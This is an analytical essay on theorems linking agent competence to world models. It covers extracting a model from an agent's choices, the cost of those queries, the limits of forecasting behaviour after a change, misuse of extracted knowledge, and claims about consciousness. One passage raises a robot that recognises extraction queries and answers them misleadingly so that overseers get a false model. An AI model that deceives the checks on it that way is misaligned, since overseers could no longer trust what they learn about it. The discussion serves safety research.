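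Records of how often AI agents finish long tasks are a poor test of the argument, because the theorem compares an agent with the best possible policy, and nobody knows how well that policy would do on most real tasks. An agent that finishes 60 per cent of its tasks could be close to the best achievable or far from it. An average across tasks also gives little information about the worst case.

Most importantly, many long tasks let an agent check its work and try again. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each attempt at a step succeeds half the time. An agent that can recognise failure and try each step up to ten times will finish the task about 91 per cent of the time. A programming agent that runs tests after every change can benefit from this even if it can't predict which change will work. Reliability on long tasks is therefore strong evidence for a world model only if the tasks require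 the agent to commit before it can find out what works.

### The cost of extracting a world model

Several proposals for AI safety need an accurate model of the agent's environment. Richens and colleagues mention checking plans before an agent carries them out, exploring safely and predicting how people will respond. Other proposals would replace agents with systems that only make predictions. A major obstacle is that model-free agents may become capable faster than people learn to model the environments they act in. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent itself. They point out that the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is also when safety becomes a greater concern.

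The extraction takes many queries. Nayebi notes that the observer needs about n · |A| · |S|² goals, where n is the number of tries at an action in each goal, |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions and 50 tries, that is 100,000 goals. Richens and colleagues mention that a binary search would be faster. It would halve the range with each query, so the observer would need at most six queries for each of the 2,000 transitions, or 12,000 in total.

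The number of states is a much bigger problem. An environment described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states. With 5 actions, even the binary search would take about 33 trillion queries, or roughly a thousand years at a thousand queries per second. The observer could avoid many of these queries by asking about groups of next states, but would still have to ask about every starting state.

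Richens and colleagues call their procedure unsupervised because the agent's policy is its only input. But each query names a state, an action and a next state, so the observer must already have a list of states. The delivery robot's owner can easily write one. For an agent that browses the web or runs a company's software, it is unclear what the list should contain. The procedure also cannot reveal a variable the observer left out, which limits its use where the agent understands the environment better than its supervisors do.

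Nayebi's method of offering bets against lotteries does not require a list of hidden states, because the bets are about observations. Nayebi suggests the method could work for frontier agents in open-ended settings. However, it recovers one prediction at a time, and checking a long plan requires a model that can update its own predictions. Nayebi proves that an observer can recover such a model if the predictions after each action and observation are a fixed linear function of the earlier ones.

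This version is demanding even on a small scale. With ten core predictions, 5 actions and 10 possible observations, the observer has to recover 5,100 probabilities. Even if the observer uses 100 lotteries for each probability (510,000 queries in total) and can find ten histories that each make one core prediction certain and the other nine impossible, the theorem's guarantee requires an average regret of about 0.00001. Nayebi expects the linear condition to hold mainly in restricted workflows that can be reset.

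Extraction also depends on the agent trying to achieve the goals in the queries. A robot that recognised these queries and answered them misleadingly would give the observer a false table, and the observer might not notice. The theorem would still be true, since such a robot does not meet the theorem's standard of competence. To check the robot's competence at "at most 6 successes in 20 tries", someone would have to repeatedly let it try the door 20 times. Those tries would directly show how often the door opens, with no need to interpret the robot's choices. Extraction therefore saves work only if the observer has other grounds for trusting the agent on untested goals.

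The extracted model's errors about rare transitions matter for safety checks. Suppose each use of a certain machine floods the lab with probability 0.001. With a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the model's estimate of that probability can be anywhere between 0 and about 0.006. A plan that uses the machine 100 times has a 9.5 per cent chance of causing a flood. The chance calculated from the extracted model could be zero or more than 40 per cent.

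### Forecasting behaviour after a change

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how far an observer can use an agent's past behaviour to predict what it will do in new conditions. They assume that the agent has a world model, chooses whatever this model predicts will be best, and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the conditions the observer has seen.

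In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Blood pressure, which has two levels, also affects recovery. In training, 40 per cent of patients recover with A and 60 per cent with B, so the AI prefers B. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one of the levels. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything in the training data but disagree about these patients:

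| | Recovery with A | Recovery with B |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model will choose B, and an AI with the second will choose A. Nobody can tell from the training data which model the AI has.

The reason is that only 40 per cent of the training patients had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Among them, B helped everyone and A helped half, which gives B an advantage of 0.2 averaged over all patients. The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond at that blood pressure. As far as the AI knows, they could add anything from −0.6 to 0.6 to B's advantage, so the total lies between −0.4 and 0.8. If 90 per cent of the training patients had had that blood pressure and had still contributed 0.2 to B's advantage,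 the remaining 10 per cent could not have reversed it, and an observer could have ruled out A.

The range depends on what the observer knows about the change and about the agent. Bellot and colleagues' bounds allow the following advantages of B over A, as the AI sees them:

| What the observer knows | Possible advantage of B |
|---|---|
| The drug fixes blood pressure, and the AI's goal is recovery | −0.4 to 0.8 |
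| The same, but the AI's beliefs about training may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a proxy that is met in at least 90 per cent of recoveries | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Something about blood pressure will change, but not what | −1 to 1 |

In the last case, Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out nothing, whatever the data. Forecasts also depend heavily on knowing the agent's goal. In the proxy case, the range is again −1 to 1 if the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery. Observing the agent in more environments can narrow the range, as can knowing something about which causes the variables share.

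An extracted table of transition probabilities would not solve this problem, because it describes what the agent's actions do in the existing environment, which the observer in the medical example already knows. A forecast for new conditions requires a causal model. Richens and Everitt's method recovers one from the agent's decisions under a large set of interventions, but an observer who needs to forecast those decisions does not have them yet.

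Some safety checks depend on facts that the transition probabilities do not generally determine. On one common definition, a decision harms a patient if the patient would have been better off with a different decision. Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour only partly determines what an agent believes about such facts. In the example, the AI could believe that choosing B over A harms nobody, or that it harms up to 40 per cent of patients. One standard definition of fairness depends on what would have happened if a person had belonged to a different group. Under that definition, behaviour never rules out that the agent considers its decisions perfectly fair.

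### Using the same knowledge for another goal

The theorems don't show which goals an agent has, but they support a warning about what its knowledge makes possible. Anyone with an accurate world model and enough computing power can work out a good policy for any well-defined goal in the same environment, without further experience of it. Richens and Everitt proved a similar result for causal models and any utility over the same variables. So if a company trains a robot to deliver parcels on a wide enough range of errands, a burglar who obtains the robot could use its world model to calculate the fastest way into the lab.

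Training the robot to refuse suspicious errands would not remove this information. The few goals that the proof uses can all be harmless questions about how often doors open. A robot that answers these well still reveals the probabilities a burglar needs, even if it refuses every burglary. Richens and colleagues see the same fact more hopefully, because learning a modest set of simple tasks might in principle give an agent enough knowledge for any task.

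A table of door probabilities, however, contains nothing about alarms or guards unless the environment's states include them, and it may be useless for a goal that depends on rare events. In a large environment, calculating a policy from the model can take too much computing to be practical. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that the robot will adopt a burglar's goal by itself. It supports concern about people redirecting a capable agent, or about training errors that leave the agent with the wrong goal, but it doesn't show how likely either is.

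Someone worried about misuse cannot rely on the theorems to guarantee that an agent knows too little to be dangerous, because they set only a minimum for what an agent knows. For example, an agent given only goals for the very next step does not need a world model, but it may still have one, especially if its training data contain the relevant information.

### From competence to consciousness?

Nayebi has suggested that robust agency may be enough for consciousness, while stressing that nobody has proved the step from an agent's structure to experience. Nayebi's paper makes no claims about consciousness. Nayebi argues that competent agents need world models, memory and persistent variables that resemble emotions. A good world model has to predict the effects of the agent's own actions, so on this argument it must include a model of the agent. The argument also holds that agents that become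 competent at the same tasks as people should develop internal states that match people's. Nayebi allows that experience may depend on how these components combine, but considers this less likely because different brains produce similar behaviour.

A world model does not have to include a self-model. A table of transition probabilities specifies what happens if the robot tries the lab door, but not whether the robot will try it or how it makes its choices. The claim about matching internal states is also weaker than it sounds, because Nayebi's theorem establishes a match only on the distinctions that the tasks test. A person and a robot who both keep track of whether the lift is working can match in this sense even if the robot does so with a single switch.

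The delivery robot is a problem for the whole argument. In a building with three rooms, it can meet the theorems' requirements on a suitable set of tasks using a list of answers and one bit of memory for the state of the lift. Anyone who thinks these requirements are enough for consciousness must accept that the robot is conscious. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs a further condition, such as a minimum complexity or a particular way of connecting the parts, and a system can be competent at the robot's tasks without meeting either of these conditions.
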